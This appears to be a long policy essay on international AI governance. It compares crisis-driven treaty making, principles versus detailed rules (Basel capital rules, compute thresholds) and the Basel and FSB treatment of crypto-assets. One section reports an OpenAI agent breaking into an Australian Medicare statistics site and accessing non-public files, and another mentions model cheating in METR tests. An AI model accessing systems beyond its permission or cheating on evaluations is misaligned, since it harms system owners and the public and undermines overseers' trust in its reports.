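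Wilkinson and colleagues think binding international rules on advanced AI are nearly impossible at present. The United States can regulate its own companies and sees little reason to accept outside constraints, while China will not let outsiders inspect confidential models. Other countries want access to the technology and are wary of strict rules. A crisis could change these calculations, but the opportunity would not last long, so Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing for it now.

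The paper compares three past crises. It argues that the response to the 2008 crisis succeeded because the harm was shared, its causes were well understood, capable institutions already existed, and officials had the authority to act quickly. Covid-19 caused far more deaths but led to few lasting international arrangements. Countries blamed each other and disputed the origin of the virus, and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything.

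The third case, the WannaCry attack of May 2017, is closer to an AI incident. The attackers used malware to encrypt files and demanded payment to unlock them. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. The United Kingdom then centralised its response to such attacks, but few international rules followed, because no international body had jurisdiction or a plan ready.

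Based on these cases, Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing draft treaties that governments can adopt in parts, depending on what has happened. Countries would agree beforehand on the main obligations and the technical language, and leave harder questions about enforcement until later. They also recommend giving AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, a formal role in emergencies. Existing organisations could extend their own plans without a treaty. For example, the FSB could apply its arrangements for financial crises to one caused by AI.

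The record of Basel III supports the advice about drafts and institutions. The paper's own example of a prepared treaty is less convincing. In 2016 countries agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to phase down a group of refrigeration chemicals. A draft had been ready for years, but no sudden disaster led to the agreement. The example shows that a draft can save time once governments are willing to act, but it is little evidence of whether a crisis makes them willing.

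Three past cases are too few to establish which conditions matter. The 2008 crisis had all four of the paper's conditions, so it cannot show whether a crisis with only two or three would produce rules.

### The case against agreeing too early

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht is more sceptical of early agreements. He argues that governments rarely accept meaningful limits before they feel the danger, and that researchers spend too much effort designing institutions nobody will join. The winners of the First World War kept competing to build warships after it ended. They signed the Washington Naval Treaty only in 1922, when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships.

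Leicht argues that governments are still discovering how important AI is, which keeps changing what they want from an agreement. If talks begin with a focus on deepfakes or jobs and AI then becomes a question of national security, more senior officials take over and reopen compromises that specialists had settled. He thinks the EU's AI Act, which began as a technical law on product safety, almost failed for this reason. The longer standards take to negotiate, the more often this can happen.

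Leicht expects a series of emergencies to produce international rules, each on a narrow subject. His model is the 2015 agreement to limit Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one risk from one country and had the support of China, Russia and the United States. He recommends keeping short, practical proposals "in the drawer" for leaders to use in an emergency. He also wants diplomats in countries such as Switzerland and India to learn more about AI, since they might have to mediate. Without this preparation, he fears a repeat of the Treaty of Versailles, which political leaders negotiated in anger after the First World War while sidelining their experts.

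Both sides therefore want drafts ready, but they disagree about how much governments can agree on before a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues hope that countries can settle the main obligations in advance, while Leicht expects any such deal to fail as priorities change.

Basel II partly supports Leicht's argument. The members negotiated it over several years in fairly calm times and had to repair it soon after the crisis began. But agreements made after a crisis can also fail. The United States helped set the output floor in 2017 and now plans not to adopt it, and as Leicht acknowledges, the Iran agreement did not last either. His objection is also weaker for simple procedures than for limits on development. A government that changes its mind about AI's military value may reject a cap on training, but it has less reason to reopen an agreed definition of an incident or a list of people to call.

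Acting after one crisis can also prepare governments for the next, because the institutions they create remain in place. The failure of Herstatt, a fairly small bank, led to the creation of the Basel Committee, and the Asian crisis of 1997 led to the Financial Stability Forum. Both bodies existed when Lehman failed. If AI follows this pattern, the most useful result of a minor incident may be a permanent body or reporting channel that governments can use in a larger one.

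### What followed the Medicare breach

In a minor incident of this kind on 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI told the government only in September and later apologised for the breach and its slow response.

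Australia then moved quickly. The government ordered a review in September, and on 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of its recommendations. One, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Albanese also announced plans for a regulator that would enforce safety standards on every frontier AI company operating in the country, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Companies would have to quickly report incidents to the government and could face fines, in amounts not yet announced. New laws could start in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

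Fewer than five months passed between the breach and these plans. OpenAI stayed silent for about three of those months, so recognition took longer than the political response. At METR's estimate of one doubling every 129 days, the time horizon of frontier models slightly more than doubled over the whole period. A duty to report incidents within days would have removed most of the delay.

The international response was much weaker. The UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September, as the breach was becoming public. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for rapid incident reporting, although the company had taken about three months to tell Australia. Dario Amodei,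 the head of Anthropic, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. This is close to what Leicht recommends.

On 9 November nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris. The governments included Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The list of signatories in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) does not include Australia, China or the United States. The signatories supported common ways of classifying incidents and sharing information about them. They promised only to consider "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", not to create a reporting body. The declaration sets no dates, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's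 Paris Call*, 2026).

The leaders in Paris met about seven weeks after the breach became public, about as fast as the G20 leaders in 2008, who first met two months after Lehman's failure. But the G20 leaders could give tasks and deadlines to the Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Forum, which had staff and half-finished drafts. No international body has comparable authority over frontier AI. The G20 may still take up the subject, since the United Kingdom wants to bring international AI norms to the group's 2027 meeting, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

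It is also unclear how much the breach contributed to the Paris declaration, which does not mention it. The declaration builds on several earlier initiatives, so France might have organised something similar anyway.

The breach fits the Chatham House account of WannaCry fairly well, since national reform followed and international rules did not. It also fits Leicht's view of American incentives. On 22 September, US President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (quoted in Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). But this test was easy for both arguments to pass, because neither predicts much international rule-making from so small an incident. The breach harmed one country, and the information the agent took has since been made public, so few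 governments had a strong reason to change their position.

Existing networks of experts can respond to AI faster than diplomats. On 22 June, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, issued a joint warning. ASD's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) says that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack, so assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated within months. The agencies did not yet know about the Medicare breach. Their statement was non-binding advice, but it came from a group that includes the United States.

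### When a crisis comes too late

The main objection to relying on a crisis to speed agreement is that a serious AI failure might leave no time to learn from it. In 2008, central bank loans to struggling banks and government deposit guarantees were expensive, but they kept the financial system working while regulators spent 27 months on new rules. Governments have no equally well-tested way to contain an AI system spreading through computer networks or helping someone release a dangerous pathogen. An AI failure could also do permanent damage, such as deaths from an engineered pandemic, whereas a bank can rebuild its capital after a loss.

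A dangerous event might also go unnoticed at first. Markets reacted within hours of Lehman's failure. In the case of the breach, the Australian government did not learn of it for about three months, and an agent doing something more harmful might have finished by then.

Supporters of both approaches partly accept this objection. Wilkinson and colleagues call their strategy second-best and want ways to shut down models in an emergency. Leicht warns that waiting until everyone understands AI could be far too late. But a draft treaty cannot contain a fast-moving failure, and a shutdown procedure works only if somebody has already built and tested it. So governments or companies would have to put these measures in place before the crisis that is supposed to make them politically possible.

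Even without a catastrophe, waiting for a crisis can take longer than an ordinary negotiation. Suppose a crisis large enough to produce agreement has a constant chance *c* of beginning in any year. If negotiation then takes 27 months, or 2.25 years, the average time until there is an agreed text is:

*1/c + 2.25 years*

This is shorter than Basel II's five years only if *c* is above 36%. If a prepared draft cuts the negotiation to one year, the threshold falls to 25%. These numbers are illustrative, and talks held in calm times might never produce a text. Preparing a draft saves time at any value of *c*, but it does not shorten the wait for a crisis, which would average ten years if the chance of a crisis were 10% a year.

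## Whether broad principles last longer than detailed rules

A treaty drafted before a crisis may go unused for ten years, and whether it is still useful then depends partly on how specific it is. A principle states an outcome and leaves the method open. For example, it might require banks to hold enough cash to survive a month of heavy withdrawals. A detailed rule fixes a method, formula or number, such as Basel I's 8% capital ratio.

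### What each form costs

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished the two by when someone decides what the law requires. With a rule, such as a speed limit, lawmakers decide in advance. With a principle, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a court decides after the driver has acted. (Kaplow's word for a principle is "standard", which has nothing to do with consensus standards.)

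Writing a detailed rule takes more work than writing a broad principle, because someone has to decide in advance what the rule should require. The extra work is worthwhile if the rule will apply to many similar cases, because under a principle people would have to guess what is reasonable and courts would have to decide it again each time.

How long the rule stays useful matters too. Suppose a rule costs *K* more to write than a principle and saves *s* in each of *n* cases a year. If its shelf life is *T* years from the agreed text and it takes *L* years to come into force, the extra cost is worth paying when:

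*n × s × (T − L) > K*

Suppose *K* is 60, there are 200 cases a year, and the rule saves 0.1 in each. With Basel I's dates, the rule is useful for about six and a half years and saves 130, which is more than *K*, so it is worth writing. If the same rule were outdated five years after the text, it would be useful for six months and save only 10. A rule whose shelf life is shorter than its lag is never worth writing, however many cases there are. Frontier AI also has few cases in which a rule could produce savings, since only a handful of companies release top models.

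Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates how detailed a law is from whether it is a rule or a broad principle. A speed limit is a very simple rule, while a court applying the duty of reasonable care may weigh dozens of facts. So when a long and detailed rule fails, the cause may be its complexity rather than the fact that it is a rule.

In his comparison, Kaplow also assumes that someone will eventually decide what a principle means. The Basel Committee has no court to do this, and the national supervisors who interpret its principles may disagree.

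### How principles-based regulation works and fails

Julia Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, argued in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008) that principles work only if regulators and firms share an understanding of what they mean. Regulators and firms build that understanding through guidance, conversations and past cases, and it can make a vague phrase quite precise. Without it, cautious firms copy each other or do more than necessary, and bold firms choose the reading that suits them.

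Principles are also difficult to enforce. Firms ignore principles that nobody enforces, but if a regulator punishes them for conduct they could not have predicted would break a principle, they start to demand detailed rules. Black also argued that principles-based regulation can build trust between firms and regulators, but may work only where they already trust each other.

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised banks until 2013, put eleven broad principles at the top of its rulebook and promoted a "more principles-based" approach in the years before the financial crisis. Politicians praised its "light touch". In September 2007 depositors queued to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that relied heavily on short-term borrowing from investors. The FSA's internal review found that it had assigned too few supervisors to the bank and not pressed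 the bank's managers hard enough about their business model. In March 2009 the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, said that the approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles".

The British record mainly shows that principles need skilled and persistent supervisors, and the FSA did not have enough of them. It is weaker evidence against principles themselves, because Northern Rock also met the detailed capital rules. In June 2007 the FSA approved the bank's own risk models under Basel II, which lowered its capital requirement, and the bank announced a higher dividend the next month. The United States, which relied more on detailed rules, also had a severe banking crisis.

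### Principles and capital rules in Basel

The Basel Committee has written both broad principles and detailed rules, and the principles have needed far less rewriting. In September 1997 it published 25 Core Principles for banking supervision, covering matters such as supervisors' powers and early intervention in weak banks. The Committee kept changes to a minimum in the first revision, according to *Basel Committee seeks comments on updated core principles*. After several revisions, the latest in April 2024, there are now 29 principles.

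The Basel Committee's principles on particular risks have lasted even longer unchanged. The Committee published principles on credit risk in 2000 and did not order a review until 2023, which led it to propose a limited update, as Finadium's *BCBS publishes consultation paper* reports. It left its 17 liquidity principles of September 2008 alone for almost 18 years. In May 2026 it agreed to consider whether they needed targeted updates, and on 18 November it agreed to consult the public on revisions, according to AiSeek's *Basel Committee Agrees to Targeted Consultation on Liquidity Principles* (2026).

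Over a similar period, the Committee replaced its capital rules twice. Haldane and Madouros (2012), in *The dog and the frisbee*, a Bank of England paper, counted the pages:

| Text | Pages |
|---|---|
| Basel I (1988) | 30 |
| Basel II (2004) | 347 |
| Basel II, the 2009 repairs and Basel III together (2010) | 616 |

National versions grew even faster. American regulators needed 18 pages for Basel I and British regulators 13, but by Basel III both countries' rules had passed 1,000 pages. Basel I had five risk weights, and a bank could work out its capital ratio with pen and paper. A large bank now has to estimate thousands of numbers for its loans, and possibly millions if its trading is included.

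However, the comparison makes principles look more durable than they are. The Core Principles do not set the amount of capital a bank needs, so banks and governments have less reason to fight over them, as with the Internet documents that nobody had to follow. The Committee can also leave a principle unchanged and put the detail elsewhere. It supplemented the 2008 principles with two numerical liquidity requirements, one of which it had to revise in 2013. Principles can also accumulate. In February 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) consulted on a shorter, consolidated version of its many guidelines, which it had sorted into 13 modules, according to A&O Shearman's *BCBS consults on consolidated guidelines and sound practices for banks and supervisors* (2026).

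A principle can also remain in force after it has stopped being enough. In the bank runs of 2023, mobile banking and social media helped depositors withdraw money much faster than before, and some banks were not ready to borrow from their central bank. More than three years later, on 8 December 2026, the Basel Committee opened its consultation on these weaknesses, according to EconoTimes' *Basel Committee Opens Consultation on Targeted Bank Liquidity Changes* (2026).

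The Core Principles have lasted for decades, but there is little evidence that following them makes banks safer. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank grade countries on them, which partly makes up for the lack of a court to enforce them. *Basel Core Principles and Bank Soundness* (2010), by Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache, compared these grades with the soundness of more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries and found no robust relationship. Countries with weak banks may have worked harder on their supervision, which would hide a benefit.

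### Simple rules against complex ones

Haldane and Madouros used the page counts to argue that complex rules predict failure badly. Fitting a model with many parameters to a short history builds accidents of the past into its predictions as if they were lasting patterns. Banks typically had 20 to 30 years of data for their credit models and less than five for their market models, which is less than one full cycle of boom and crisis.

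They first tested the idea on about 100 banks that had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. They counted 37 of these as having failed in the crisis because they were wound up or needed government help. Before the crisis, the failed and surviving banks had similar risk-weighted capital ratios, but the failed banks' leverage ratios, which ignore risk weights, were 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a statistically significant difference.

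The result reversed among some 8,500 mostly small American banks, 442 of which failed. In this group, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. American banks already had to meet a leverage requirement, which may have pushed some into riskier assets that only the risk-weighted ratio reflects. Alternatively, small banks may be easier to model.

In another test on the small banks, Haldane and Madouros compared a model that used five indicators with models that used only one. When they estimated the models from 100 banks and predicted failures among the rest, the five-indicator model did worse than assuming the average failure rate. With 1,000 banks, it did better than the average but still worse than a single measure of liquidity. Aikman and colleagues also found that simple indicators often did better for large banks in the crisis. The two studies are not independent,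 since both drew on the work of Gerd Gigerenzer and Sujit Kapadia.

The tests support simple rules more than broad principles. Regulators can still set a simple rule such as a leverage ratio at the wrong level. Basel III set the ratio at 3%, but Haldane and Madouros calculated that the largest banks would have needed more than 7% to guard against failure. Banks can also respond to a leverage ratio by taking more risk with each asset, so Haldane and Madouros wanted regulators to give it and the risk-weighted ratio equal weight. Basel III uses both. Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) compare this to packing a coat, sunscreen and a helmet for a ski trip, because each requirement protects against a different danger.

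Haldane and Madouros wanted more room for supervisors' judgement, with fewer and much more experienced staff. But banks can use discretion too. In a 2013 speech published by the BIS, Haldane compared the capital rules, which let banks use their own models, to cases in which people had graded themselves, such as teachers in Chicago who altered their pupils' test answers. Such rules look detailed but leave banks much of the freedom that a vague principle would.

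### The training-compute threshold

Lawmakers who wanted an equally simple rule for AI chose computing power. Training a language model takes a huge number of additions and multiplications, roughly:

*operations = 6 × parameters × tokens*

Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), on about 15.6 trillion tokens (pieces of text). The training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A developer with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which were standard in 2024, needs about a month to reach 10^25.

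President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's Senate Bill 53, signed that September, uses the same threshold to define a frontier model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, exceeds the EU threshold but not California's.

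The number has obvious attractions. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and a regulator needs no test that a model could cheat on. But its meaning changes as training methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. After *m* months, a model that once needed *C* operations needs only:

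*C × 2^(−m/8)*

After 27 months, the time Basel III took, this is about a tenth of *C*, with an interval from a quarter to a fortieth. A model that would have needed 10^26 operations would then need about 10^25, the European threshold. One example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It rivalled OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests, although the published figures for its underlying model imply only about 3 × 10^24 operations.

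Reasoning at run time further weakened the link between a model's capability and the computing power used to train it. Models such as o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024, give better answers when they reason for longer before replying. The thresholds do not count the computing power this uses, because it is used after training. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 probably took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable model.

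The threshold also catches more and more models that are no longer at the frontier. When EU negotiators agreed on 10^25 in December 2023, very few models exceeded it. By June 2025, two months before the Act's duties for such models began to apply, Epoch AI counted more than 30, so the threshold no longer picked out only the few most capable.

Researchers disagree about whether a threshold based on computing power is useful. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computing power and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for such a threshold to work. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended the threshold in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but only as a first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine more closely. Some errors are tolerable in a first filter, because a harmless model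 above the threshold only creates some paperwork for its developer. Missing a capable model below the threshold is a worse error, so regulators need another way to catch such models.

Lawmakers have kept compute thresholds but supplemented them. The AI Act lets the European Commission change its threshold and designate models below it, using criteria such as test results and numbers of users. Developers above the threshold can argue that their model does not belong there. California reserved its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and told a state agency to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan went further in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) and proposed regulating companies that spend heavily on AI research instead of individual models. This would cover run-time reasoning and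 models used only internally, but it could miss a small company that copies a leading model cheaply.

### Starting with principles and tightening later

*From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, proposes that governments first require developers to follow broad safety principles, closely monitor how they do so, and quickly build up expert regulators. Governments would then add more specific rules as good practice became clear. The paper assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that safety methods are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve those methods.

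California's law partly follows this pattern. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law mostly leaves the methods to them, but it sets some specific requirements, such as reporting critical safety incidents within 15 days. The EU combines general duties in its AI Act with a more detailed code of practice.

Letting developers choose their methods has the weakness that Haldane saw in banks' own models. METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol showed that results can depend heavily on how the tester counts cheating. If a law required only "adequate" testing, two companies could count cheating differently and publish results that nobody could compare. A skilled regulator would notice, but many jurisdictions do not have one. Schuett and colleagues recognized that their approach depends on expert regulators, and an international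 version would need them in every member country.

Tightening principles into rules is also harder for a consensus body than for a national regulator, because each new rule needs everyone's agreement. The Basel Committee did this for liquidity, but under the pressure of a crisis. If AI principles took six years to become rules, developers might by then have built their systems and habits around the loosest reading of the principles.

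### Which content suits which form

The best form depends on how fast the content ages and on whether regulators need to compare results.

| Content | Suitable form | How it ages |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to tell about a serious incident, and by when | Granular rule | Slowly, since it does not depend on what models can do |
| Duty to look for dangerous abilities before release | Principle | Slowly |
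| The tests and pass marks | Granular rule, kept outside the main text | Within months |
| Which developers or models to examine | A number, plus a power to add and remove cases | In about two years, judging by 10^25 |
| Protection of model weights | Principle, with technical details kept outside the main text | The duty slowly, the details quickly |

Incident reporting is the clearest case for a fixed number. The FSA's eleventh principle required firms to tell the regulator anything of which it "would reasonably expect notice", which leaves room for argument about what firms must report and how soon. OpenAI took about three months to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, which would clearly have been late under a 15-day limit.

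Tests are the hardest case, because regulators need comparable results but any named test soon goes out of date. The members could agree on the duty to test and let a smaller technical body choose and replace the tests. They would then have to accept changes they had not each approved.

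## How global bank regulators responded to crypto-assets and stablecoins

Since 2019 the Basel Committee has tried to write a detailed rule for crypto-assets, a technology that keeps changing, which makes them the closest test in finance of how hard it would be to set a standard for AI. A crypto-asset is a private digital asset that relies on cryptography and a shared electronic ledger, usually a blockchain, to record who owns it. A stablecoin is a crypto-asset designed to keep a fixed value against something else, usually the US dollar. Most issuers aim to do this by holding reserves and promising to buy the coins back.

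### From a warning to a standard

The Basel Committee first addressed crypto-assets in its *Statement on crypto-assets* (March 2019). It called the market small and banks' direct exposures very limited, but warned that growth could threaten financial stability. Hintze's *The BIS-BCBS-FSB View of Crypto* (2019) lists the risks the Committee saw for banks, including price swings, cyberattacks and money laundering.

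The Basel Committee's *Designing a prudential treatment for crypto-assets* (December 2019) asked the public how capital rules should work and sketched an example for high-risk assets. Central Banking's *Basel Committee proposes illustrative prudential framework for crypto assets* reports that, under this example, banks might have to deduct some holdings in full from their best-quality capital. The final standard, agreed three years later, sets almost the same charge for the riskiest assets, so the Committee was already considering roughly its toughest requirement in 2019.

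The Basel Committee published a full proposal in June 2021, a second draft in June 2022 and the standard on 16 December 2022. Agreement took 18 months from the first full proposal, compared with 60 for Basel II. One likely reason is that few banks had a crypto business to defend. At the end of 2021, only 19 banks reported any crypto exposure to the Committee. Their exposures totaled about €9.4 billion, or 0.01% of the total exposures of all the banks it monitored. The collapse of the crypto exchange FTX in November 2022 also made it hard to argue for lenient rules a month later.

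### How the standard sorts assets

The text in force, the Basel Committee's *Cryptoasset exposures*, divides crypto-assets into two groups, each with two parts. Group 1 is for assets that meet four conditions:

1. The asset is either a digital version of a traditional asset, such as a bond, or a stablecoin with a mechanism that keeps its value steady at all times.
2. Holders have clear and enforceable legal rights.
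3. The network the asset runs on is well managed, and every participant and transaction is traceable.
4. The companies that store, transfer or redeem the asset are under supervision or follow suitable risk management standards.

Stablecoins must pass further tests. The issuer's reserves must cover all coins even in extreme stress, and a supervisor must impose capital and liquidity requirements on the issuer. Coins that rely on an algorithm to adjust their supply cannot qualify.

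All other crypto-assets go into Group 2. The capital a bank needs at the 8% minimum depends heavily on the group:

| Group | Assets | Capital for a holding of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Digital versions of traditional assets that meet the conditions | Usually the same as for the traditional asset, for example $8 for a corporate bond with a 100% risk weight |
| 1b | Stablecoins that meet the conditions | About $8 for a dollar coin, if the bank has an unsecured claim on an issuer with a 100% risk weight |
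| 2a | Assets that fail the conditions but are large, heavily traded and possible to hedge | $100, less an allowance for hedges |
| 2b | Everything else | $100, with no allowance for hedges |

The charge for Group 2b comes from a risk weight of 1,250%. For a holding of $100:

*100 × 1,250% × 8% = 100*

The bank must therefore fund the whole holding with its own capital, so depositors lose nothing even if the asset becomes worthless. A bank that also keeps Basel III's 2.5% buffer needs total capital of 10.5% of its risk-weighted assets, or about $131 for the same $100, which is more than the asset is worth.

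The standard also limits a bank's Group 2 assets, which should generally stay below 1% of its Tier 1 capital and must not exceed 2%. For a bank with $50 billion in Tier 1 capital, those limits are $500 million and $1 billion. If the bank exceeded the higher limit, all its Group 2 assets would be subject to the 2b charge. These capital charges and limits generally do not apply when a bank only stores crypto-assets for customers, but the rules on operational risk do.

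### The exclusion of public blockchains

The Committee's decision to keep assets on permissionless blockchains out of Group 1 has held up worse than the standard's other design choices. On a permissionless blockchain, such as Bitcoin or Ethereum, anyone can help process transactions without asking for approval. When the Committee published the standard, it promised to study whether assets on these blockchains could qualify for Group 1.

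A year later, the Basel Committee concluded that some of the risks of these networks "cannot be sufficiently mitigated at present", though it acknowledged that technical solutions might develop rapidly. Its *Cryptoasset standard amendments* (2023) explains that the networks depend on outside parties whom banks can hardly vet or stop from causing disruption. The Committee also cited concerns about money laundering, privacy and when a payment becomes final.

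But the industry was building on permissionless blockchains. The two largest stablecoins, Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC, both circulate on them, so neither could qualify for Group 1b, a category for stablecoins. The asset manager BlackRock launched a digital fund on Ethereum in March 2024, and the bank JPMorgan began testing a token for deposits on a public blockchain in 2025.

Suppose an issuer backs a dollar stablecoin entirely with short-term government debt and offers it on two networks. A bank might need $8 of capital for every $100 of coins it holds on a private network that meets the conditions. It would need $100 if the coins were on Ethereum, even if the issuer, the reserves and the holder's legal rights were the same.

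The 1,250% weight assumes a total loss. That is harsh even for bitcoin, but it makes more sense there because bitcoin has no issuer or reserves and lost more than three-quarters of its value between November 2021 and November 2022.

The Committee also had grounds for caution about public blockchains, and nobody has shown that the risks it listed have disappeared. But it was a mistake to make the outcome all or nothing when the standard contains a more gradual tool. Authorities can add a capital charge for weaknesses in the technology behind Group 1 assets, which starts at zero and rises if they observe problems. The Committee could have admitted assets on public blockchains to Group 1 with a high charge and lowered it as evidence accumulated. As written, the standard lets each authority tighten the treatment of Group 1 by itself, but all the members must reach a new agreement to relax the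 treatment of public blockchains.

### A moving start date and an unfinished review

The Committee originally wanted the standard in force on 1 January 2025. In May 2024 its oversight body postponed the date by a year, as Markets Media reported. Ledger Insights reported that the stated reason was to help all members apply the standard fully and consistently.

The Basel Committee used some of this time to settle questions it had left open. Its *Cryptoasset standard amendments* (July 2024) clarified which stablecoins qualify for Group 1b. For example, an issuer's reserves should consist mainly of safe, short-term assets, and banks must regularly test whether a coin holds its promised value. According to Finadium's *BCBS finalizes disclosures for banks’ crypto asset exposures, stablecoins upgraded*, the Committee also approved common tables for banks to disclose their crypto-asset holdings,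 and it thought existing rules broadly captured the risks of stablecoins that banks issue themselves.

Sixteen months later the Committee was reconsidering the standard. Donald Trump had returned to office promising to support the crypto industry, and on 18 July 2025 he signed the GENIUS Act, the first US federal law on stablecoins. The Act lets bank subsidiaries and other licensed companies issue dollar stablecoins. Issuers must hold at least a dollar of cash, short-term government debt or similar assets for every dollar of coins, and regulators must set capital and liquidity rules for them. A licensed coin could therefore meet many of the conditions for Group 1b, but the Basel standard would still put it in the same group as bitcoin if it ran on a public blockchain.

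Investment Executive's *Basel Committee to accelerate crypto review* reports that financial trade groups asked regulators to pause and revise the standard. By October members were discussing an overhaul, after what Bloomberg Law's *Stablecoin Surge Prompts Review of New Global Bank Crypto Rules* (2025) called a "US-led pushback". On 19 November the Basel Committee (2025) agreed to "expedite a review of targeted elements". It cited recent market developments and did not mention the GENIUS Act. Its chair, Erik Thedéen, who also heads Sweden's central bank, told the Financial Times that the growth of stablecoins might call for a different approach.

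The standard's official start date came six weeks later. Hong Kong applied it on time, but the United States and the United Kingdom had not put it into their rules, and Singapore had postponed it until at least 2027. Competitive pressure probably contributed to the delays, as it did with the final Basel III rules.

The expedited review has run late. In February 2026 the Basel Committee promised an update later that year, and it repeated the promise in May. In a notice of 3 December, it announced that the review was continuing and that the update would come in the first quarter of 2027, according to FinWave Japan's *バーゼル銀行監督委員会、銀行の暗号資産エクスポージャー健全性基準のレビュー継続、更新は2027年1〜3月期* (2026). The Committee did not specify in the notice which elements were under review, and it has not decided to change any of them.

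By then the review will have lasted between 13 and 16 months. The 2024 amendments took seven months to go from proposal to final text and another 17 months to reach their start date. At the same pace, a proposal in March 2027 would take effect in spring 2029, more than three years after the Committee decided to speed up the review.

The standard narrowly fails the shelf-life test. The Committee began its expedited review 35 months after publishing the text, but the standard was not due to take effect until 36 and a half months after publication. It would have passed with the original start date of January 2025, about 24 months after publication, so the extra year meant to give all members time to implement it changed the result. A review is weaker evidence of obsolescence than the proposal that ended Basel I's shelf life, since the Committee could still keep the text. But the exclusion of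 public blockchains was arguably out of date well before the review began.

### Libra and the FSB's principles

The FSB set broad principles for stablecoins after Facebook forced it to take up the subject. On 18 June 2019, Facebook announced Libra, a stablecoin it planned to launch in 2020 with more than two dozen partners. Facebook's services had over two billion users, so Libra could have become a major means of payment almost immediately. Central banks feared that people in countries with weak currencies would switch to Libra, and that a run on it could spread to the markets where its reserves were invested.

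The FSB published ten recommendations on "global stablecoins" in October 2020, 16 months after the announcement. They asked governments to make sure that regulators had the powers to oversee such coins, to regulate them according to their functions and risks, and to cooperate across borders. Issuers would need sound governance and would have to explain holders' rights to redeem their coins. The recommendations applied regardless of the kind of blockchain used.

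Libra never launched. Several partners, including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal, left within four months of its announcement. The project scaled back its plans, changed its name to Diem and sold its assets in January 2022, after US regulators made clear that it could not go ahead. National authorities could stop it without an international standard because Facebook had asked for their approval first. Tether issued its stablecoin without waiting for a global framework, and the total value of its coins grew from about $3.5 billion when Facebook announced Libra to more than $180 billion by November 2025.

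The FSB's principles also needed revision. In May 2022 TerraUSD, a stablecoin that relied on an algorithm and a linked coin instead of ordinary reserves, lost its value within days. In July 2023 the FSB published a framework that covered crypto-assets in general and tightened the stablecoin recommendations. Under the revised recommendations, holders should have a strong legal claim and be able to redeem their coins promptly, and issuers should not rely on algorithms to keep the value stable. The revision came 33 months after the first version, about as long as the Basel standard lasted before its expedited review. But the FSB could strengthen its ten recommendations without changing their structure, while the Basel Committee has to reconsider which assets belong in which group.

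Countries acted slowly even though the recommendations were broadly worded. In October 2025, five years after the first recommendations, an FSB peer review found significant gaps and inconsistencies in how countries had implemented the 2023 framework. Many had made progress on rules for crypto exchanges and similar businesses, but few had finished rules for global stablecoins. The review warned that companies could exploit the differences by moving to places with weaker rules. Principles saved time on drafting, but each country still had to write the detailed law, and some had to decide which agency would enforce it.

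### Market growth and national laws

The size of the market at each step shows how early the international bodies started. These figures are approximate, since trackers count different coins:

| Date | Step | All crypto-assets | Stablecoins |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Basel statement | $140 billion | $3 billion |
| June 2019 | Libra announcement | $290 billion | $4 billion |
| December 2019 | Basel discussion paper | $200 billion | $5 billion |
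| October 2020 | FSB recommendations | $360 billion | $20 billion |
| June 2021 | First full Basel proposal | $1.6 trillion | $110 billion |
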